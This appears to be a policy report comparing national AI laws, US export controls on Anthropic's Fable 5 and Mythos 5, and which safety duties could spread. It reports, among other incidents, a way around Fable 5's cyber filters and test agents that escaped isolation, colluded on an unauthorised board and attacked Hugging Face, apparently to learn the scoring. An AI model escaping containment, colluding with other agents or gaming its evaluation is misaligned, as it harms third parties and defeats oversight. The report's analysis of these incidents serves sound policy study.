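The Korean law took effect on 22 January 2026. It puts extra duties on "high-impact AI" in ten areas, including health care, hiring, lending and education. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's client briefing, companies must plan how to protect users, arrange for human oversight and document their safety measures, but they only have to "make efforts" to assess the effect on fundamental rights.

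Each company decides for itself whether its system is high-impact, and can ask the science ministry if it is unsure. The ministry had received only about ten such requests by September 2026, according to the Seoul newspaper 서울신문's report *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과* (2026). At that time, the ministry was rewriting its guidelines on high-impact systems and hoped to finish in January 2027.

Korea's AI law has no counterpart to the EU's ban on social scoring, and it makes certification by an outside body voluntary, Anda Bologa notes in an article for CEPA. Its largest fine is 30 million won, or about €21,000. The EU's maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models is at least €15 million, about 700 times as much.

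Korea adopted the EU's method of identifying the most capable models by the computing operations used to train them, but set the threshold at 10²⁶, ten times the EU's 10²⁵. In Korea, exceeding the threshold creates no presumption and is only one of three conditions. A model must meet all three, according to *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a guide by the law firm ZwillGen. Schwab and colleagues describe the other two as tests of whether the model is state of the art and how severe its risks are.

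A developer with 10,000 chips, each performing 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach the EU's threshold after about 23 days of training and Korea's after about 231 days. If the developer stopped after 100 days, it would have used about 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU would presume that the model poses a systemic risk, but Korea's rules for high-performance models would not apply to it. A government can therefore borrow a technical measure from the EU without adopting the EU's standard.

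Korea's rules on deepfakes are more specific. According to ZwillGen, the guidelines require deepfake videos to display a logo throughout. This requirement is closer to a technology standard than most of the Korean law, but it is guidance, and Korea did not copy it from the EU Act.

The law can apply to foreign companies whose conduct affects the Korean market, as Korean competition law does. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reports that large overseas developers will have to name a local representative, as the EU also requires.

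Enforcement has barely started. According to the US International Trade Administration, the Korean ministry will generally defer investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life or human rights violations. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, argues that the government used its implementing decree to neutralise the law. It quotes official documents that describe the delay as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

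The South Korean government says openly that it wants to promote the AI industry. In September 2026 the science minister wrote that a country trying to catch up could not slow down as the leaders could, according to The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development* (2026). Under the first amendments to the AI Basic Act, in force since July, public bodies are to consider AI products first when they buy, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026).

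Korean members of parliament introduced nine more amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August (안, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*, 2026). One would let the state designate models that threaten national security or public safety, which would bring Korea closer to the EU's rules for systemic risk. Another would exempt simple image editing from the labelling duty. In November the national AI strategy committee decided to amend the existing law before writing new ones, with a separate law for defence (김, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*, 2026).

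Brazil's bill is closer to the Act. It sorts AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk, and bans those with excessive risk. Almada describes the bill as inspired by the Act but with more emphasis on fundamental rights. The Senate approved it in December 2024 after industry had secured weaker rules for some high-risk systems. It was still before the lower house at the end of July 2026, more than three years after its introduction. The bill would require providers to report serious incidents, but leaves the deadline to an authority that has not set one.

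Meanwhile, other Brazilian institutions have written binding rules. The council that governs the courts requires them to report problems with generative AI within 72 hours, and the electoral court regulates synthetic campaign material. Neither rule applies to model developers. Brazil therefore has the second-largest number of binding provisions in the sample, although it has not passed its main AI bill.

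Chile's government modelled its AI bill closely on the Act. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues they expected the bill to go no further in its present form. One recalled that universities, companies and civil society groups had opposed it at public hearings, and both said the government that took office in March 2026 had not supported it. According to another expert, a milder measure had more effect. The consumer protection agency recommended that companies tell customers when they are dealing with AI, and chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now do so.

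Kenya and Nigeria also have demanding bills that have not passed. Kenya's, from February 2026, would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers. Schwab and colleagues note that countries with small AI industries tend to draft the strictest duties, but say their data cannot establish whether the two are related. Outside the sample of twenty jurisdictions, Kazakhstan and Vietnam passed general AI laws in late 2025 that took effect in early 2026. Like the Act, Vietnam's law sorts systems by level of risk. The statement that binding duties are rare outside the EU therefore applies only to the sample.

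### Why the Act is hard to copy

European competition and data protection law spread partly because it was easy to copy, but the AI Act is harder. In an argument that CEPA summarises, Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin calls the Act a patchwork of product-safety audits, fundamental-rights tests and voluntary codes. Even EU lawyers find it hard to interpret.

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, describes the Act as mostly procedural. It requires companies to manage risks, document their choices and assess their own compliance, and leaves the details to technical standards and codes of practice. A legislature that copied Article 55, for example, would get a duty to test models that pose a systemic risk, but not the Code of Practice that explains the tests or the office that reads the results. The GDPR's deadline for reporting a breach, by contrast, can work in another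 country as soon as somebody is there to receive the reports. Almada adds that many countries lack the technical and legal expertise to apply the Act's rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

The EU has postponed its high-risk rules until December 2027, so other governments cannot yet see how they work. A country that had copied the original timetable would now be on an earlier schedule than the EU. CEPA also points to the cost of the Act, which makes providers of high-risk systems pay for assessments and documentation before selling them, whereas Britain and Japan let companies release a product and monitor it afterwards.

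Governments also have less to gain from copying the AI Act than they had from copying the GDPR. The AI Act has no equivalent of an adequacy decision, so a Korean company that sells AI in Germany has to meet the Act's requirements regardless of Korean law. This may explain part of the difference in adoption better than drafting quality does, because the GDPR is not a simple law either.

Almada also expects active resistance. Companies that can cheaply produce a separate European version have no reason to lobby for a similar law at home, and may lobby against one. Some governments want control over their own technology and its rules, known as digital sovereignty, and may choose not to follow Europe.

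### Other templates

A government that wants an AI policy can choose from several models. The OECD adopted principles for AI in 2019, five years before the Act. The Act and the Council of Europe's treaty now use the OECD's definition of an AI system, so a foreign law that defines AI in the same words as the Act may also have taken them from the OECD.

The G7 group of large economies followed in 2023 with the Hiroshima Process, a voluntary framework for the developers of the most advanced AI systems. According to Schwab and colleagues, it was the first international agreement to single out AI by its capabilities instead of its uses. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions they cover belong to its group of supporters. A government can support it without passing a law, which suits countries such as Japan that prefer voluntary rules.

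The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty binds the states that ratify it, but its duties concern AI in general, and Schwab and colleagues found none specific to general-purpose models. CEPA reports that Switzerland has decided to put the treaty into effect through small changes to existing laws instead of copying the EU AI Act. Norway is adopting the Act itself. Eleven non-member states took part in the treaty negotiations, five of them from Latin America and none from Africa.

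The African Union wrote its own AI strategy in 2024, which is not binding. Okolo and Raji find that it uses some of the Act's language but has a different list of risks, which includes environmental damage, unemployment and the loss of African knowledge and cultural identity. A Nigerian bill from 2023 requires companies to assess risks but does not sort AI systems into risk levels as the Act does.

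China offers the most distinct alternative. It has no general AI statute and regulates one technology at a time, with rules for recommendation algorithms in 2022, deepfakes in January 2023 and public generative AI services in August 2023. Under the generative AI rules, providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment, register their algorithms and keep their output in line with "core socialist values". Other governments could borrow the registration system without the political content. Crum notes that Bradford, in a later book, saw China's approach to digital regulation gaining ground, mainly in undemocratic countries. He also reports that the success of the Chinese model DeepSeek reduced China's interest in cooperating on regulation.

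### Learning, side effects or too early to tell

Crum thinks the Brussels effect is the wrong theory for AI. He prefers experimentalist governance, which Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin developed to describe regulators who face the same problem without knowing the best solution. Each tries its own approach, watches the others and copies what seems to work. No single regulator sets the standard for everyone, although policies may become more alike over time.

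Crum's argument is partly about the market and partly about the Act. AI raises uncertainties that no regulator understands well, and customers can replace an AI application more easily than they can leave a social network. Companies can also adapt applications to each country, so Bradford's condition of non-divisibility does not hold. The Act controls high-risk systems mainly through national authorities and general-purpose models mainly through the Commission, and either approach may turn out to matter more. Crum doubts that other countries will copy a law that keeps so many options open.

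Korea fits this description well, since it took the idea of a computing threshold but changed both the number and the legal test. Crum's first point is weaker for the most capable models, which few companies can afford to train and which are harder to vary by country. The theory also predicts that the EU will learn from others, but there is less evidence of that. The OECD's definition and the Code of Practice, which drew on developers' existing safety frameworks, are two examples, but neither came from another state's experience with its own law.

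Other scholars worry about what would happen if the Act did spread. Crum summarises a 2024 argument by Almada and Anca Radu. The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power, and it based the Act mainly on its power to regulate the single market. The Act therefore treats AI largely as a product that must be safe before it is sold. This approach works well for harms whose likelihood and severity engineers can estimate, such as a machine injuring its operator. It works less well for discrimination or mass surveillance, where each decision may do little harm but many together do a great deal. A country that copied the Act would inherit this weakness, even though its own constitution might not require the product-safety approach. People might also assume that a product that meets European rules respects their rights.

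In this view, a successful Brussels effect could weaken the rights that the EU wants to promote. Brazil's bill suggests that legislators can avoid this by borrowing the Act's risk levels and strengthening the protection of individual rights. The danger may be greater in countries with few technical staff, which have more reason to copy the text unchanged. So far, too few countries have passed close copies to test the argument.

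Almada (2025) and CEPA both think it is too early to judge the Act's influence on foreign legislatures. The history of competition law supports them, because most of the countries that moved closer to the European model did so only after 1985. CEPA adds that a major AI accident could lead politicians to look for a ready-made law. But waiting can settle the question only if someone says in advance what would count as failure. Schwab and colleagues propose repeating their survey after twelve months. Useful signs by then would be whether Korea has started to impose fines and whether any of the bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria has become law.

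### American pressure

Governments that are weighing European-style rules also have to consider how the United States will react. On 21 February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum called *Defending American Companies and Innovators from Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines and Penalties*. It tells officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines or policies burden American companies. Almada cites it as a sign that the United States wants to push back against European regulation.

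Canada shows that such a threat can work. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's 3% tax on the revenue of large digital companies, most of them American. Two days later, just before the first payments were due, Canada announced that it would repeal the tax. The same threat might have less effect on AI safety rules than on a tax, or on countries that, unlike Canada, do not send most of their exports to the United States.

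Trade deals can have a similar effect. In a joint statement with the United States in November 2025, South Korea promised that its digital laws, including rules for online platforms and fees for using telecoms networks, would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. A month earlier, CCIA (2025), an American technology trade association, had objected to several parts of Korea's draft AI decree, including its transparency duties and definition of high-impact systems.

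The dates don't support the conclusion that American pressure softened the Korean law. The ministry announced the delay in fines on 17 September 2025, before the trade association published its comments and before the joint statement. Parliament left out the EU's bans and large fines in December 2024, before Trump returned to office. Korea's wish to build its own AI industry explains these choices better. The promise may still make it harder to tighten the law later.

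The EU has also faced American pressure. Crum reports that American complaints, along with similar ones from European companies and politicians, led the Commission to consider pausing the Act in 2025. The EU gave practical reasons for the delay that followed, but the pressure may also have contributed. The effect of American pressure is hard to measure because a government may drop a proposal before anyone outside has seen it.

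## American law at the source: state statutes and export controls on models

The governments that Schwab and colleagues surveyed can act against a foreign model only when someone offers or uses it on their territory. The United States can act much earlier, because most leading developers build their models and have their offices, staff and bank accounts there.

The timing matters because a developer's choices during training determine much of what a model can do. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. Whether a model can produce them depends on its training data and on how the developer teaches it to refuse, but once the model is on sale, people anywhere can use it to make them. If the developer's home state required it to remove the dangerous data, customers in Chile would also get the safer model, without any vote in Chile's parliament.

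A foreign regulator can close only its own market, so a developer can leave that market or make a separate version for it. Neither option helps against a home state that regulates training itself. To avoid those rules, the developer would have to train its models in another country, much as Google scanned books in the country whose copyright law suited it. Training is harder to relocate than scanning because it needs huge data centres and specialist staff.

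Home law also has limits. American rules on training do not bind a Chinese developer that trains in China, and an American developer can switch off a filter for customers abroad unless the law forbids it. The home government may even want fewer safeguards. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm's overview of American policy, reports that the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to restrict uses of its models, including fully automated killing and domestic mass surveillance.

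### California, New York and Illinois

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so the binding American rules for frontier developers come from the states. California's governor vetoed a strict bill in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025. It has applied since January 2026 and covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company must:

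- publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report with each new frontier model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally
- report critical safety incidents to the same office

SB 53 also protects employees who warn the authorities about serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the published framework. These penalties make a developer's voluntary promises enforceable, but SB 53 is almost entirely a compliance norm, and the developer still decides what level of risk to accept.

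New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027. Legislators brought its text close to California's law, but gave developers less time to report an incident and set up an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Illinois's SB 315 also requires independent audits from 2028, which neither New York nor California does.

The main differences between the European rules and those in California and New York are:

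| | EU, models with systemic risk | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶, with revenue over $500 million for most duties | As in California |
| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office, under the Code of Practice | Public | Public |
| First report of a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
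| Checks by outsiders | Experts test the most capable models, under the Code | Not compulsory | Not compulsory |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

A developer can reuse much of its work across all three regimes, because each requires it to explain how it identifies and handles severe risks. The fines differ far more than these requirements do, because only the EU's maximum rises with a company's turnover.

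The definitions of an incident also differ. Schwab and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Gomez and colleagues, which found that "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", the terms SB 53 depends on, have no direct counterpart in the EU Act. Most of California's incident categories require a death or injury. An agent's break-in to another company's servers that hurt nobody would count mainly if the agent had deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

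Gomez and colleagues also found gaps in incident reporting, which Schwab and colleagues found again in the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Developers do not have to report near misses, and no rule provides for counting related incidents together when each is too small to report. These gaps remain even though the developers are in the United States.

SB 53 explicitly covers the risks of models that a company uses only internally, while it is disputed whether the EU Act reaches such models.

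### Federal attempts to displace state law

Federal law overrides, or pre-empts, conflicting state law, but this normally takes a statute or a rule that Congress has authorised an agency to make. Congress has so far refused to pre-empt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

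The Trump administration then tried other means, listed in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and antitrust agency, sought comments on a statement that federal policy already pre-empts some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to pre-empt these laws.

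Political pressure has worked against state AI laws without a court ruling. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on frontier developers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had the same 10²⁶ threshold as California's and had cleared a House committee without dissent. It died in the Senate. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI that was closer to the EU's high-risk rules than California's SB 53 is. After xAI and the Justice Department sued, Colorado replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker law based on notices.

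Technology companies want one national rule because separate state laws raise the cost of keeping several versions (S in the company's decision rule). In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, the head of the trade association CCIA complains that some states require online services to verify users' ages while restricting the data they could use to do it. The frontier statutes of California and New York are too similar to cause many such conflicts. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, answers that states can test different approaches, and he plans to reintroduce his bill.

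The leading proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes their earlier draft, which would have barred state laws for three years. The July bill covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on these developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois statutes.

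In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Trahan proposed a federal floor instead, which would override only state laws that are less protective than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, Trahan has not released the full text, and President Trump could veto the bill. If it became law, duties that began in the states would bind frontier developers nationwide.

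### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The federal government has already used export law to intervene in the release of models. The episode lasted less than three weeks.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Officials had shelved a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. Under the order, none of this authorizes any "mandatory governmental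 licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

On 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had filters against requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for cyber defence. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Soon after the launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around them, getting Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

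At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on it needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, in the United States or abroad. American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that he cited the risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern obtaining the models, but Anthropic said he gave no details. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer, and no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched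 off both models for everyone, including Americans.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that applying the directive's standard to every developer would halt almost all new releases. The company supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies several ways in which the letter departed from earlier practice:

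- The department had never controlled a model itself as a technology. An earlier rule covered model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that someone could copy.
- It treated using the model over the internet as an export. In published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had said that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. A bill to give it that power was still before Congress.
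- It relied partly on rules about military intelligence in particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick which criteria he had used and whether other developers' models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court ruled on whether the department had.

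**26 June.** Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and kept the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step.

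On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Its commitments to the government included earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious ways around those safeguards, and computing power for government testing.

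### A safety norm or a cut-off

The episode changed a product worldwide, though no foreign government asked for the new filter. It is less clear whether the change made the world safer. Anthropic says that several older and weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that the new filter blocks more harmless requests from programmers. It also says that government testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, and the Commerce Department has published no assessment against which to check it.

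Other developers learned from the letter that releasing a model without the government's approval is risky, but not what a safe release requires. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they avoid the voluntary route (S&P Global (2026)). He also said the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not have to. The executive order created no licence, but the threat of export controls gives developers a strong reason to volunteer. The government thus spread a norm of pre-release review among its own companies without writing it into law.

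Regaining access depended on Anthropic's filter and its agreement with American officials, and no foreign state or company had to adopt any safety rule. The power to restrict access to models resembles the power to cut a foreign bank off from dollar payments, but the Treasury uses the latter to make banks change their controls. AI customers also have alternatives, since less capable models stayed on sale throughout.

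The controls went further than the government intended. Lutnick's letter covered foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't separate them from Americans in 90 minutes, so Americans lost the models too. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. With that data, a company can cut off foreigners alone, so Americans may not lose access next time and would then have less reason to object.

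HSF Kramer advises companies abroad to plan for losing access to American models. That risk also gives foreign governments a reason to want their own models, which American rules at the source would not cover.

### Chips in return for security

An earlier American policy did place requirements on foreign companies. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department published a Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It used the world's dependence on American-designed AI chips as leverage and divided countries into three groups. The United States and eighteen close allies faced almost no limits. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could get essentially no advanced chips. Everyone else could buy a limited number, about 50,000 per country over two years.

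A company from the large middle group could get far more, up to about 320,000 chips over the same period, if it became a "validated end user". To qualify, it had to meet American requirements for cybersecurity, physical protection of its data centres and staff vetting, and report regularly to the department. A data centre in India or Brazil would have had to adopt American security practices to grow, whatever its own government required. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

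The framework made a benefit conditional, as the EU's adequacy decisions do, but individual companies could earn it as well as governments. Some of the requirements drew on the detailed technical security controls that the US government already sets for its own cloud suppliers. In that respect the framework came closer to exporting a technology standard than SB 53 does.

Nobody knows whether the framework would have worked, because in May 2025, two days before most of its rules were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind them and told officials not to enforce them. The administration said the rules would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Chip companies had also warned that customers would turn to Chinese suppliers. Foreign companies will accept security conditions only while they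 cannot buy good enough chips without them.

Since then, the department has mostly argued over who may buy chips. According to Lau and colleagues, it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped. In November it issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. It also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Nvidia has begun to require some cloud providers abroad to verify where its chips are, passing a compliance duty to its foreign customers as companies under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act do to their distributors.

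### The White House accord

Concern about AI safety grew after the July incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Meta had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control to which the companies agreed:

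1. The company monitors its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for attempts to get into systems without permission.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes problems.
3. An outside auditor checks both.
4. An independent committee of the board reviews the audit reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord's design comes from corporate governance. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, American listed companies have had to organise their financial reporting in a similar way, with internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent audit committee. Under that regime, however, a public body inspects the auditors, and executives can go to prison for certifying false accounts. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called it "morally binding". Some lawyers have also questioned how clear and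 strict its controls are.

On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, when they also aim to have held a first board committee review, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they meet these deadlines, the six companies will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires independent audits. The controls should also have effects abroad, since monitoring during training covers the model that everyone will use.

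The promises may gain some legal force because the FTC can act against companies that deceive the public. It opened an investigation of several AI developers this autumn. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also warned that large companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. Bradford attributes the same motive to exporters who want foreign rules adopted at home.

Ferguson is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that President Trump announced in October and is due to report early in 2027. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says the group will cover the risks and opportunities of AI. According to media accounts in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group's charter includes whether developers should be legally required to tell the government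 about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. California and the EU already require reports of some such incidents.

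## Which AI safety duties could spread, and the proposals to make them

The Super Intelligence Force is considering whether developers should have to report security breaches. Governments and researchers have proposed other duties: publishing a safety framework, testing models for dangerous capabilities before release, protecting model weights from theft, and limiting or pausing training. Some of these duties would spread abroad much more easily than others, depending on whether outsiders can detect violations, whether compliance changes the model or only the paperwork, and how much a rival gains by ignoring the rule.

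### Five duties compared

Anyone can see whether a developer has published a safety framework, but finding out whether its staff follow it requires access to the company. A rival that doesn't publish one saves little more than the time needed to write it. Frameworks have therefore spread quickly, from the companies' own policies to the Seoul commitments, the EU's Code of Practice and the laws of California and New York. Like the compliance programmes that American prosecutors spread through bribery cases, they can exist on paper without staff following them. ABB had settled two bribery cases before it started paying bribes in South Africa. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, discusses ten gaps in the control of AI, including in the independent verification of developers' safety claims.

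Serious incidents are harder for outsiders to see, and they usually become known only if a victim notices. A developer that says nothing avoids bad publicity and investigations. The duty to report incidents resembles a bank's duty to report suspicious payments and the GDPR's duty to report data breaches within 72 hours. Most of the work is paperwork, but a company can't report what its AI agents did unless it records their actions, and it will probably use one recording system for every country.

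Regulators might get more reports by sparing companies that come forward, as cartel leniency programs do. But cartel members hurry to confess because an accomplice might confess first, and an AI developer usually has no accomplice. Its own employees are the people most likely to expose it, so much of the pressure to report would have to come from whistleblower protection, which SB 53 provides and the British committee also discusses.

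Outsiders need the developer's cooperation to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. They can test it once it is on sale, but by then it may already have done harm. The results apply to every copy of the model, and a bad result may lead the developer to retrain it or add filters. A rival that skips the tests can release its model earlier. The nearest precedent is merger control, where companies must wait for clearance. One authority's refusal usually stops a merger everywhere, but a developer that fails a European test can still sell its model in other countries.

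Weak protection of model weights may go unnoticed even after a theft. Better security benefits every country, and it changes the buildings, computers and staff access around the model rather than the model itself. Developers already have a reason to protect their weights, which are their most valuable asset, so a rival gains less by ignoring a security duty than by skipping tests. Strict security still costs money and can slow researchers down. The American chip framework of January 2025 is the closest precedent. It offered foreign data centres more chips in return for better security. A duty to protect weights makes no sense for developers that publish them.

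The duty to limit or pause training is the hardest to spread, because outsiders may be able to see that a data centre is busy but not what it is computing. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that even a company that rents out computers can't always tell whether a customer is training a model or running one.

If a developer pauses training, rivals that continue could take its customers and perhaps a lasting lead. Suppose the developer earns €500 million in the EU and a three-month pause would cost it €1 billion worldwide. It can't pause only for Europe, because it trains one model for all its customers. If the EU made the pause a condition of selling there, the developer would be €500 million better off leaving. An order from its home government would be much harder to escape.

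For the same reason, the United States hardly enforced its ban on foreign bribery before the 1997 treaty. Developers could also agree to slow down, but this might breach antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from limiting output together.

| Duty | Can outsiders see a breach? | What it changes | What a rival gains by ignoring it | Closest earlier regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes if it is missing, rarely if staff ignore it | Paperwork | Little | Anti-bribery compliance programmes |
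| Report serious incidents | Only if a victim or employee speaks up | Paperwork and monitoring | Less bad publicity, fewer investigations | Banks' reports of suspicious payments, GDPR breach notices |
| Test before release | Only with access to the model | The model or its filters, if the results are bad | An earlier release | Merger control |
| Secure model weights | Rarely, even after a theft | Security around the model | Lower costs, faster research | The 2025 chip framework |
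| Limit or pause training | Hardly at all | Whether and when the model exists | Customers and possibly a lasting lead | Foreign bribery before the 1997 treaty |

The duties that change models the least are the easiest to spread. Pre-release testing might spread more easily than the table suggests if governments accepted one another's results, because a developer would then need to pass only one set of tests.

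### What market access cannot reach

A government that controls access to its market has power over companies that want to sell there, but AI can do harm before anyone sells it. In July 2026, agents whose hacking ability OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

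The attack took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). A rule requiring OpenAI to report the incident immediately would have achieved nothing before then, because OpenAI did not know it had anything to report.

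Government testers have had similar trouble. Schwab and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents against real systems or people across ten test runs. More testing before release can therefore create risks unless testers contain the agents properly.

Companies also use models internally, for example to write software, and may do so for months before selling them. The EU's power over a company depends mainly on whether the company wants to sell there, and lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers incidents during internal tests. California requires developers to assess the risks of internal use, which it can do because they have offices there. Another state could claim authority over an attack that damages computers on its territory, as antitrust authorities do over foreign cartels, but it would have to find out who was responsible.

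Another gap is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A developer that gives its model away may earn nothing in the EU and so have little to lose if it is shut out of that market. The developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded, and users can retrain a model to stop it refusing requests. Filters that run on the developer's own servers don't come with the download. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 denied Europeans the rights to some models, but a licence can't prevent a download. The British committee's list of gaps includes the lack of stronger safeguards for these irreversible releases.

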